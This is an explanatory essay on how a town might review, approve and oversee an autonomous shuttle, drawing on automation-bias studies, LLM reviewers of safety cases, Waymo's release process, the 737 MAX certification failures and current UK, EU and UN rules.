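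Advice can also be wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was incorrect. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Every radiologist saw suggestions throughout, so the study can't show how they would have done without any.

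People may also lose skill by relying on a machine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, and changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It does not prove that relying on AI reduces skill, but a reviewer who always has a language model at hand could plausibly get worse at reviewing without one.

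The direction of these results probably carries over to safety reviewers, particularly the tendency to overlook what the machine has not flagged, but there is no good basis for transferring the percentages because the two jobs differ. A screening reader spends a minute or two on each case and sees hundreds a week, whereas a safety reviewer may spend weeks on one argument and discuss it with colleagues. That extra time should make it easier to notice a machine's omissions. On the other hand, a radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy or a later scan whether a decision was right, while a safety reviewer may never find out. Unlike a mark on an X-ray, a language model can also give persuasive reasons for its conclusions.

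A tool can help reviewers find more flaws overall despite automation bias. In an invented example, a reviewer working alone finds half the flaws in an argument. With a tool, the reviewer confirms 90 per cent of the flaws it flags but finds only 25 per cent of the others. If the tool flags 70 per cent of all flaws, the reviewer now finds about 70 per cent instead of 50. The tool helps overall as long as it flags more than about 38 per cent. But if it can never detect a hazard that nobody wrote down, the reviewer would find half as many of these missing hazards as before, and the overall improvement would hide this.

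### How well language models review

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on safety arguments from healthcare, cars and computing. They converted each argument from a diagram into structured text, and the models reviewed it against four criteria from the standard for a common notation. The reviewer must work out what the argument is, check its structure, check that it is complete and clear enough, and try to defeat it. The standard lists these criteria in order of difficulty, and trying to defeat the argument takes the most knowledge of the subject. They also varied the prompts. Some gave only the criterion, some added steps to follow, and some included an example of a human review.

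DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Yu and colleagues concluded that models can be effective assistants but can't yet replace human reviewers, because they sometimes reported problems that didn't exist and often produced comments too general to be useful. A comment such as "Consider adding more evidence" could apply to nearly any safety case.

The scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, but a review could score well on all three and still miss a fatal flaw in the argument. To find out how many flaws a model misses, researchers need to test it on arguments with known flaws. The cases were also publicly available, so some may have been in the models' training data.

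As of October 2026, these models are several generations old. Newer ones would probably write better reviews, but it is less clear how many more flaws they would find. The closest recent evidence is the benchmark of formal specifications by Amster and colleagues, in which even the two-step method missed some known defects. A safety argument is longer and vaguer than those specifications, and many of its flaws depend on facts about a street that the text doesn't mention.

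In March 2025, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA assessed the wider evidence in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. According to Yu and colleagues, Graydon and Lehman concluded that only further research could settle whether language models can do this work. Bloomfield adds that they criticised the lack of a rationale for using language models in assurance cases at all. This criticism still applies to much of the research. Showing that a model can produce a review doesn't establish which problem the review solves, or whether a checklist would have solved it with fewer resources.

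Some proposals give language models a larger role. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a panel of language models that replaces human experts in estimating the probability that each claim is true. An outsider can repeat the procedure, which is an advantage over asking experts in private. But repeating it tests only whether the panel is consistent, and models trained on much the same text may agree closely while being wrong for the same reason.

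For the same reason, a model from a different developer should review what a model has drafted. Even then, a supplier who knows which model the town uses could keep rewording the safety case, without changing the shuttle, until that model produced no more objections. The supplier could do this without intending to deceive anyone, since removing objections one at a time looks like ordinary good practice.

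### Does the reviewer understand the argument?

Bloomfield worries that automation will outpace understanding, but also describes the benefits it might bring. A tool that assembles cases from reusable theories could reduce errors, produce cases faster, remove needless variation and show designers their alternatives. The tool would apply a theory, such as the theory of what makes a test campaign valid, the same way each time, so reviewers could concentrate on whether the theory is sound and relevant.

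Bloomfield also lists reasons these benefits might not appear. Many fields have no reusable theories yet. Checking a theory may take as much understanding as checking the whole case. Reviewers who receive a finished argument may discuss it less and miss the unexpected insights that come from building one together. The argument may also go out of date, for instance if the tool keeps citing a street survey from before the new school opened.

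People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it step by step, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A reviewer who has read a clear summary of the shuttle's safety argument may sincerely believe they understand the argument when they do not.

Bloomfield proposes two documents to expose such gaps. The Understanding Basis is a structured argument that the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. It identifies the simplifications people rely on and explains why they are acceptable. For example, treating the detector as having a range of 15 metres is false but useful, provided everyone knows when it stops being useful. The Personal Understanding Statement is one person's account of what they understand, which evidence counts for and against the system, which doubts remain and what would change their mind. The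 town engineer's statement might explain why the shuttle must slow down before a wet stretch rather than on it. Others can then question the engineer about it.

Bloomfield would also add "designed friction", deliberate pauses and questions that prevent reviewers from simply accepting a tool's output. Reviewers might have to retell a formal argument as a story, find the error in a plausible but flawed output, or defend the case after losing access to the tool.

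Nobody has tested these proposals, and they could easily turn into more paperwork. A language model can write a convincing Personal Understanding Statement in seconds, and an official under pressure might sign it as readily as the Nimrod officials signed the safety case, so the statement is useful only if somebody questions the official about it in person.

There is also a strong argument that automation would give people more time to understand a safety case. Yu and colleagues note that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A reviewer who spends days chasing references has less time to ask whether the hazard list is complete. Suppose the shuttle's safety case contains 400 claims and the reviewer has 80 hours, or 12 minutes per claim. If software can settle 300 of them, such as those about version numbers and arithmetic,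 the reviewer has 48 minutes for each of the remaining 100.

Breast screening also provides some support for this view. In 2025, Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI sorted the X-rays by risk. Most went to one reader instead of the usual two, and the riskiest went to two. The readers also saw the AI's marks. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. So a well-designed division of work can save time and find more, despite the risk of automation bias. The researchers could demonstrate this because doctors could confirm which women had cancer, but safety reviewers have no equivalent test.

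Whether the saved time benefits the review depends on who controls it. If the developer uses the new software to cut the reviewer's 80 hours to 20, each of the 100 difficult claims gets 12 minutes, as before, and the software only saves money. The town should therefore fix the number of hours for human review before it knows how much time the tools will save.

### A procedure for the shuttle's review

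A sensible procedure would use machines to settle what they can and measure what people and language models contribute to reviewing the rest. No study has tested these steps together, but each addresses a weakness described above.

1. The developer runs the mechanical checks and fixes what they find before the review starts. Reviewers then don't waste time on broken links or mismatched versions. They receive no overall score, which might make them less careful.
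2. Somebody outside the review team plants flaws in a copy of the argument and keeps a sealed list. Nobody knows how many real flaws there are, so planted ones are the only direct way to measure what share a reviewer finds. They should vary in kind and include missing hazards as well as bad inferences. The original stays untouched, so that no planted flaw can reach the approved version.
3. At least two people review the argument separately, including one who knows the route or has operated similar vehicles. Each records a judgement and a list of objections before seeing any from a machine. A model's silence then can't persuade them to overlook something, and the town can see what they would have found alone.
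4. A language model reviews the same copy without seeing the people's objections. It should come from a different developer than any model that helped to write the case. The reviewers then answer each of its objections in writing. People who have already committed themselves to a view may dismiss good advice, and having to give a reason makes this harder.
5. Each reviewer defends the argument in front of a sceptical colleague, without the tool. The colleague might ask what happens to the proof in the rain, or which single test result would make the reviewer reject the shuttle. Someone who has only read a fluent summary is likely to get stuck. Regular practice without the tool may also help to preserve the skill.
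6. The organiser opens the sealed list, counts what each reviewer and the model found, and passes the results, with all unresolved objections, to whoever signs the approval.

Suppose the organiser plants 20 flaws. One reviewer finds 12 of them, the model finds 14, and 10 are on both lists. Together they find 12 + 14 − 10 = 16, which is four more than the reviewer found alone and two more than the model did.

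The reviewer misses 40 per cent of the flaws and the model 30 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss 12 per cent, or an average of 2.4 of the 20, and together they would find 17.6. They actually missed four together, which suggests that the same flaws are hard for both, but chance alone would produce at least this much overlap about one time in seven. Twenty flaws are also too few to measure the reviewer's detection rate precisely. Finding 12 of them is compatible with a true rate between about 36 and 81 per cent, so the town would need to combine results from many reviews before comparing reviewers or models.

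The share of planted flaws found also gives a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If the reviewer and the model found 80 per cent of the planted flaws and eight real ones, there were probably about ten real flaws, and two are still in the argument. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which are limited to flaws that someone had already thought of.

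The four flaws that both missed deserve more attention than the total. If they are of different kinds, another careful reading may catch more. If all four are hazards that the argument leaves out, a second language model would probably miss them too, and the town would do better to show the argument to a bus driver who works the route.

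## Approving the system for use and answering for the decision

After the review, somebody has to decide whether the shuttle may carry passengers. That person has the proof, the test results and a list of objections, some of them unresolved. Approval combines three acts that the same person need not perform, though people usually talk about it as a single decision.

### Confirming, accepting and being liable

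Confirming means establishing that the evidence meets the criteria. Suppose the town will tolerate at most one failure to stop in ten years, which at 200 encounters a day is one failure in 730,000 encounters. Software is at least as reliable as a person at comparing the developer's figure with this limit and confirming that the evidence covers the installed version. But if no person checks the evidence, the town loses the chance that someone will notice a bad criterion. An engineer doing the same comparison might ask why the limit covers pedestrians but not passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes.

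Whoever accepts the residual risk agrees, on behalf of the people exposed to it, that it is worth bearing. A program can print "accepted" whenever a number is below a limit, but it is applying a decision people made when they set the limit. If a program replaced the human approver, the town would lose someone whom residents can question and who can reject a shuttle that meets every criterion because the criteria no longer suit conditions on the street.

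Being liable means paying compensation, losing a licence or facing punishment if the judgement was wrong. Software owns nothing and can't be punished, so it can't be liable. The liable party doesn't have to be an individual, since a company or an insurer can compensate a victim, but who is liable must be settled in advance. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, note that when nobody is clearly responsible for a system, oversight can suffer and people can miss hazards.

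### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published an unusually detailed account of how it approves new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before each release. It leaves out the targets, so an outsider can't tell how strict the process is.

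| Criterion | What Waymo calculates or counts | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Share of the planned hazard analyses completed | Whether the analyses are broad and deep enough |
| Cybersecurity | Ratings of possibility and impact for each weakness | How hard an attack would be, and how harmful |
| Verification and validation | Requirements that have passed their tests | The risk from those that have not |
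| Collision avoidance testing | Results in staged conflicts, compared with a model of a good driver | Which model and scenarios to use |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers | How far to trust the comparison |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded vehicles | What rates are tolerable in each setting |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of violations | What each rule requires, and a sample of events |
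| Vulnerable road users | Collision rates and scores for pedestrians, cyclists and others | The notable events, taken together |
| High-severity events | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios, and how often new ones turn up | How many dangerous scenarios remain unknown |
| Conservative severity estimates | Share of reported bugs dealt with | The worst plausible result of each bug |
| Risk management | Open issues and overdue ones | Whether to approve each issue |
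| Field safety | Problems found in service | Whether to restrict or suspend the service |

Even the criteria that look most mechanical rely on judgement. To predict collisions, Waymo combines real collisions with simulated ones. When a test driver takes over, software works out what the car would have done otherwise, which requires a model of how other road users would have reacted. In an earlier account, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Webb, Smith and colleagues acknowledge a fair degree of uncertainty about these reactions and about how well humans drive.

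Senior staff weigh the twelve results together, without a formula. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources into one number. Each method's owner runs it and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of technical and managerial leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which in 2020 consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, then decides.

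The Board must also approve or reconfirm the targets before each round of evaluation. This is a good rule because it stops people from choosing a target after seeing the result. But missing a target does not automatically block a release, since no criterion takes formal priority over the others. Zabolotnii's tests, described earlier, showed how good results can hide a bad one when people or programs average them. Favarò and colleagues, however, say that a single event can still stop a release, and report that this has happened.

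Waymo describes no procedure for settling a disagreement. The Board can change the committee's guidance on targets, and senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, but an expert who objects has no stated right to a veto or a written reply. Disagreements therefore seem to be settled by rank. A separate team writes the safety case that tests the whole process, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This gives some protection, although all of these people work for Waymo.

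The Board decides both whether and how to release the software. It can exclude dense fog, update a few cars first, cap the fleet's mileage or allocate more of the miles to a city where the cars have done well. The town could also limit its approval of the shuttle. If the shuttle's estimated failure rate is one in 730,000 encounters, the estimated chance of a failure in the first month is about 0.8 per cent. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is about 8 per cent in a month but 63 per cent in a year. Approving one month at a time therefore limits the harm from a bad estimate, provided somebody examines the results before extending the approval.

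### What the law asks for in late 2026

Waymo's Board both confirms the evidence and accepts the risk on the company's behalf. The law can assign these two tasks to separate bodies, and four sets of rules divide them in different ways.

The newest is a UN regulation on automated driving, which the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. More than a fifth of those countries would have to object to block it.

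According to a law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must use a safety management system and a safety case, which an authority reviews, to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes audits of the management system, and the manufacturer must continue to monitor and report on its vehicles in service. Japan's representative explained during the negotiations that the drafts rely on these measures more than on tests with pass/fail criteria, according to reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

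This choice gives people more to do, because software can easily decide whether a car has passed a fixed braking test, but somebody has to read a safety case. The negotiators also discussed who must be competent to read it. Countries in the agreement recognise one another's approvals, and Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements would apply to the authority that receives an approval as well as the one that grants it. The British representative said they would apply only to the granting authority. A country could therefore accept a vehicle based on a safety case that nobody there is qualified to assess. It would still control whether the vehicle may drive there, since, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out, the regulation does not automatically permit driverless vehicles on public roads.

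The EU's type-approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, set criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from simulation software. So an authority may consider a program's results, but it must also assess whether the program can be trusted.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the three acts most clearly. The Secretary of State authorises a vehicle after deciding that it can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorisation names a company, the authorised self-driving entity, that answers for how the vehicle drives. A service with no one in charge on board, such as the shuttle, also needs a licensed operator. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the government or give it false safety information. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle compensates victims first and can then recover the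 money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 scheme is not yet fully in operation. The government must first issue a statement of safety principles, and the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), updated in June, still only summarises responses to a call for evidence about what the statement should contain.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers products such as warehouse robots and generally excludes road vehicles. If a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must involve an independent organisation, called a notified body, in assessing it. The manufacturer still signs the declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for the product. The term "self-evolving behaviour" could be read to include or exclude a network that stops learning before it goes on sale. A manufacturer that wanted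 to avoid an outside assessment would have a reason to say that such a network no longer evolves.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They concentrate on systems that assist people or work with them, so they would not cover an aircraft that flew itself without supervision. EASA also studied formal proof as a way to verify learned components in a 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace.

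| Rules | Who decides | Standing of a machine-issued certificate |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | A national approval authority | Possible evidence in the safety case, but not approval |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Secretary of State | Not mentioned; could serve as evidence |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A notified body assesses, and the manufacturer declares conformity | Not mentioned; could go in the technical file |
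| EASA's proposal on AI | EASA or a national aviation authority | Possible evidence of compliance, but not approval |

None of the four treats a software-issued certificate as approval. But they also don't forbid an authority from relying heavily on one, so an overworked official could approve whatever the checker accepts without breaking any of these rules.

### A third category of certificate

The shuttle also fits badly into the older division between certifying people and certifying equipment. Fisher and colleagues trace the certification of people to the medieval guilds, and say that machines needed certifying too once they began to take over some of the work. On the road, an inspection certificate covers the car and a licence covers the driver, but in the shuttle, part of the equipment does the licensed driver's job.

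The Royal Navy has the same problem with autonomous weapons and ships. It certifies equipment as "safe to operate", on the basis of a safety case, and trains people to "operate safely". Named duty holders own the risks, and more serious risks need more senior holders. Britain's armed forces set up this structure after Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the Nimrod. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues argue that neither category suits a system that makes its own decisions. Equipment authorities can't assess unpredictable decisions the way they assess conventional software, and organisations that train people don't know how to validate training data.

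Spayne is a serving Royal Navy weapon engineer doing doctoral research at Cranfield University. The team proposes a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", to complement the other two. The hardware and ordinary software would still need conventional certification, and people who might have to step in would still need training. The new category would cover the learned decisions, through checks on the training data and monitoring in service. A new system would receive only interim accreditation until it earned full accreditation through consistent performance, and the authority could withdraw accreditation at any time. Before any of this, the developer would have to answer a series of go/no-go questions, including whether the system needs to be autonomous at all.

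The evidence comes from a literature review and 20 interviews with people from the Ministry of Defence and industry. Most interviewees confused automated systems, which follow fixed rules, with autonomous ones. All agreed that people should be able to raise or lower a system's level of autonomy. Some described developers of ships and cars who had left out manual controls and then had to add them or abandon their trials.

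The interviews show that experienced people lack a shared vocabulary. That is a good reason to clarify the categories, but it isn't evidence that the new category would make anything safer. Spayne and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary. Cranfield University's *Bridging the assurance gap where human and machine certifications overlap* says that no policy exists in this area, that the idea has provoked "fierce debate" at conferences, and that workshops are still testing it. The military setting also limits how widely the idea applies. The team explains in *Operating itself safely* (2025) that duty holders also manage departures from ordinary safety and maritime law. A naval commander may accept extra danger for military gain, but a town has no comparable reason to put pedestrians at risk.

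I doubt Spayne and colleagues' suggestion that repeated satisfactory performance can build trust in a machine much as it does in a person. A short test reveals much less about a neural network than about a learner driver, for the reasons given in the discussion of testing, and Waymo, in its 2020 account, calls a basic driving test too low a bar for an automated driver. Good performance on one route with one software version should count towards full accreditation only for that route and version.

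### What the regulator delegated on the Boeing 737 MAX

A town that lets software confirm the evidence delegates part of its approval. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegation to people can fail.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

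The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. Congressional investigators and the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing, eventually including the safety assessment of MCAS. Such delegation is normal, because the FAA can't employ enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft.

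The gaps in the FAA's knowledge of MCAS mattered more. In an early design, MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at low speeds. The *Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had submitted still gave the lower figure. Later that year, an international panel of aviation authorities found that separate groups at the FAA had each received fragments of information about MCAS, so few people could assess it as a whole. FAA staff agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had changed it to act at low speeds.

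Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. It did not tell the FAA about a simulator session, described in the House transport committee's 2020 report, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time they indicate a high nose, and never to overpower the pilots. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to validate assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features, and to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf. By then, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It did not start returning some of that work until September 2025, when it let Boeing issue certificates in alternate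 weeks.

Some of these failures would be less likely with software. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey cited by the House committee, 39 per cent of respondents who did this work perceived undue pressure. A proof checker is not subject to such pressure, and anyone can rerun it, which the FAA could not do with an engineer's judgement. A program that compared the safety analysis with the installed software would have found 0.6 in the first and 2.5 in the second within seconds, provided somebody had linked the two.

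An automated checker would not have found the four-second assumption, which was consistent with everything else in the file. Software also can't become uneasy and telephone the regulator. Several people at Boeing knew facts that would have changed the FAA's view, and any of them could have spoken up. They failed to do so, but a checker can never report what lies outside its inputs. It also repeats a mistake on every vehicle it assesses, while a hundred engineers would probably make different ones.

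The conflict of interest also remains. A developer that runs the checker chooses which files to check, just as Boeing decided what to tell the FAA. The town should therefore run the checker itself, on software taken from the shuttle. It can fairly safely let others confirm that the stated criteria are met, but it should examine the assumptions itself and require the developer to report any change to them, even one the developer considers small.

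### Withdrawing approval after incidents

An approval is based on a prediction, so the authority needs a way to act if the prediction is wrong. A Waymo recall shows that acting can be difficult even when the facts are simple.

American drivers must stop for a school bus while children are getting on or off. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past a stopped bus. Reuters reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, including five in November, after Waymo said it had developed updates to solve the problem. The district asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day until it could be sure the problem was fixed. Waymo kept operating and pointed to its low rate of injuries compared with human drivers.

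That reply concerns only the overall injury rate. A fleet can injure fewer people than human drivers do and still have a specific, repeatable fault that endangers children. Favarò and colleagues similarly call for evidence about individual events as well as overall rates.

A recall requires the manufacturer to report a defect and remedy it, and for software the remedy can be a download. It does not withdraw an approval, and the federal government had none to withdraw because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. States can go further, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits within about three weeks of the collision described earlier. The state said this was partly because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The school district in Austin had no power to stop the cars, although it had the best information about its own buses.

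Somebody also has to decide when a repair has worked. Nineteen cases in about 13 weeks is roughly one and a half a week. At that rate, even if the update had changed nothing, there would be a 22 per cent chance of one week without any cases and a 5 per cent chance of two in a row. Two weeks was therefore about the shortest useful trial, provided the buses were running and their cameras were recording as before.

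The town should write its own power to suspend the shuttle service into the approval, rather than leave suspension to the developer. It can let software suspend the service automatically, as the earlier discussion of runtime certificates suggests. A person should decide when to restore the service, after finding out what went wrong.

### Whether a signature only supplies someone to blame

A sceptic might say that if software confirms the evidence and an insurer pays the victims, people add little, and the official who signs is there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

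Three cases provide good evidence for this view. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. The only individual prosecuted over the 737 MAX was a technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted. Officials had signed the Nimrod's safety case, but their approval did not protect anyone.

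But these people had little power to change the result, or didn't use the power they had. The objection holds for signatures like theirs. Whether it applies to the person who approves the shuttle depends on three conditions.

The official must have the authority to refuse approval, lower the speed limit, restrict the route or suspend the service, without losing their job or needing the developer's consent. The official's record gives some indication of whether this authority is real. If an official has approved 50 releases in a row without attaching a condition, either the developer is excellent or the official's approval is a formality, and the town should find out which.

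The official also needs more information than a summary with every criterion marked as met. They should see failed tests, unresolved objections, every assumption that has changed since the last approval, and the names of engineers they can question alone. The FAA, for example, had the authority to reject MCAS but didn't have the facts that would have given it a reason to do so.

Time is the condition that organisations most easily neglect. If the developer issues an update every two weeks and a proper review takes 80 hours, the reviews take 2,080 hours a year, which is a full-time job with no holidays. An official with other duties will start to skim. The town could pay for more reviewers or accept fewer updates. It could also let software confirm routine updates that stay within limits people have already accepted, and reserve the official's time for updates that change the risk.

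The last option is attractive, but it requires somebody to decide which updates are routine, and Boeing's enlargement of MCAS passed as a modest change. The developer shouldn't make that decision case by case. The town can list in advance the changes that always go to a person, such as a retrained detector, a different braking assumption, a new street, or any increase in what the software can make the vehicle do. A program can compare each update with the list and send it to the official if it matches an item or if the comparison is inconclusive.

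The official's liability should depend on how they made the decision. A shuttle that exactly meets the town's limit of one failure in ten years has about a 10 per cent chance of a failure in its first year, so a collision in March doesn't prove that the approval in January was careless. If the official faced punishment for every collision, the safest course for them would be to refuse every shuttle, including one that would have been safer than the bus it replaced. The developer and its insurer should compensate the injured person whether or not the official was at fault. The official should answer for ignoring an objection, signing without reading the evidence, or leaving the shuttle in service after learning that an assumption was false.
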